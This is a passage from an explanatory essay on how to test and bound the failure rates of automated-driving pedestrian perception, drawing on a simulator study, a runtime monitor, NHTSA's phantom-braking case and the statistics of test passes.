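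In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a simulator to test a camera network that had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility, its reliability was 99%. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it failed 31 times without warning.

If 99% reliability means one failed scenario in 100, the balance between the two kinds of failure depends on the mix of driving:

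| Share of difficult scenes | Failures in difficult scenes, per 10,000 | Failures in ordinary scenes, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 95 |
| 1% | 31 | 99 |

For this network, premise 4 holds only if difficult scenes make up more than about 3% of driving. The figure is rough, because one failure in 100 is consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. The network is also old, and a modern system would fail less often in both kinds of scene. But the pattern would remain if its developer improved detection in fog and glare faster than in clear light.

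Yang and Wang also added a monitor that checked whether confidence stayed high and whether tracked pedestrians vanished. It caught 29 of the 31 silent failures. In the other two, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. They propose a rule for such cases that compares the network's label with the pedestrian's true class. A simulator can supply the true class, but a car on the road would need another sensor or network to determine it.

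Real failures in ordinary scenes are easier to find when they make the car brake. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in model year 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars with adaptive cruise control engaged. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaint reports and gives 29 June 2026 as the closing date. The agency closed the case without requiring action from Tesla, according to its *PE22002 Close Resume*.

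The Brake Report attributes the events to driver assistance misreading the road ahead, which would make perception the main cause. It also notes that the decline in incidents coincided with software updates in February and March 2022 and with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That switch began in mid-2021, well before NHTSA opened the case, so the updates seem to explain the decline better.

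The complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate. There is about one for every 590 of the 695,000 cars, but one complaint may describe dozens of events, and most drivers never complain. The complaints do show that drivers can notice and report a fault when the car brakes for no visible reason. The opposite error usually produces no complaint, because if the network misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never learn that the system failed to detect it.

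Showing that premise 4 is true therefore takes a lot of driving. To support a limit of one failure without a visible cause per million hours under the zero-failure rule, a developer needs three million hours of ordinary driving without such a failure, and reviewers who would have noticed one. A developer with that evidence would already have most of what it needs to support a low overall failure rate directly. The tests in fog and glare would add little to that evidence and can't replace it.

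### What a pass supports and what would support more

A pass still supports a useful but limited claim. If a car avoids the dummy in 300 of 300 runs on a dark road, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of encounters with that dummy, at that speed and in that light. Repeating the runs after each software update can show whether the new version is much worse. Failures can be informative after far fewer runs, as when a few runs were enough to show that two of IIHS's three cars had a problem with reflective strips.

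A tester could extend the claim from one dummy to pedestrians in general by drawing the test cases at random. Recordings from the roads where the car will operate would supply the clothes, postures and walking speeds, and the developer would not know the selection in advance. Three hundred passes would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate across the pedestrians in those recordings. These runs would take more work than repeating a single case, because someone has to dress and program the dummy differently each time. They would still be too few to rule out a fault that affects one pedestrian in 1,000.

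For premise 4, a developer could send a random sample of ordinary driving to human reviewers, along with data from a better reference sensor. The sample has to include scenes in which the car reported no difficulty and nothing happened, because silent failures would be in those scenes.

Premise 3 can be checked against failures on the road. Investigators would trace each one to a cause and record whether the test catalogue already contained it. Then:

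total failure rate ≈ failure rate from catalogued causes / share of road failures with catalogued causes

Suppose tests support a rate of one failure per million hours from the causes in the catalogue. If 30 of 40 failures on the road had causes in the catalogue, the total rate is about 1.3 per million hours. If only four did, it is ten per million hours. The calculation needs a fair sample of failures, including those that caused no harm, and the developer must finalize the catalogue before the failures occur. Otherwise, the developer could add "chain across a driveway" after the first collision with one and count that collision as having a cause already in the catalogue.
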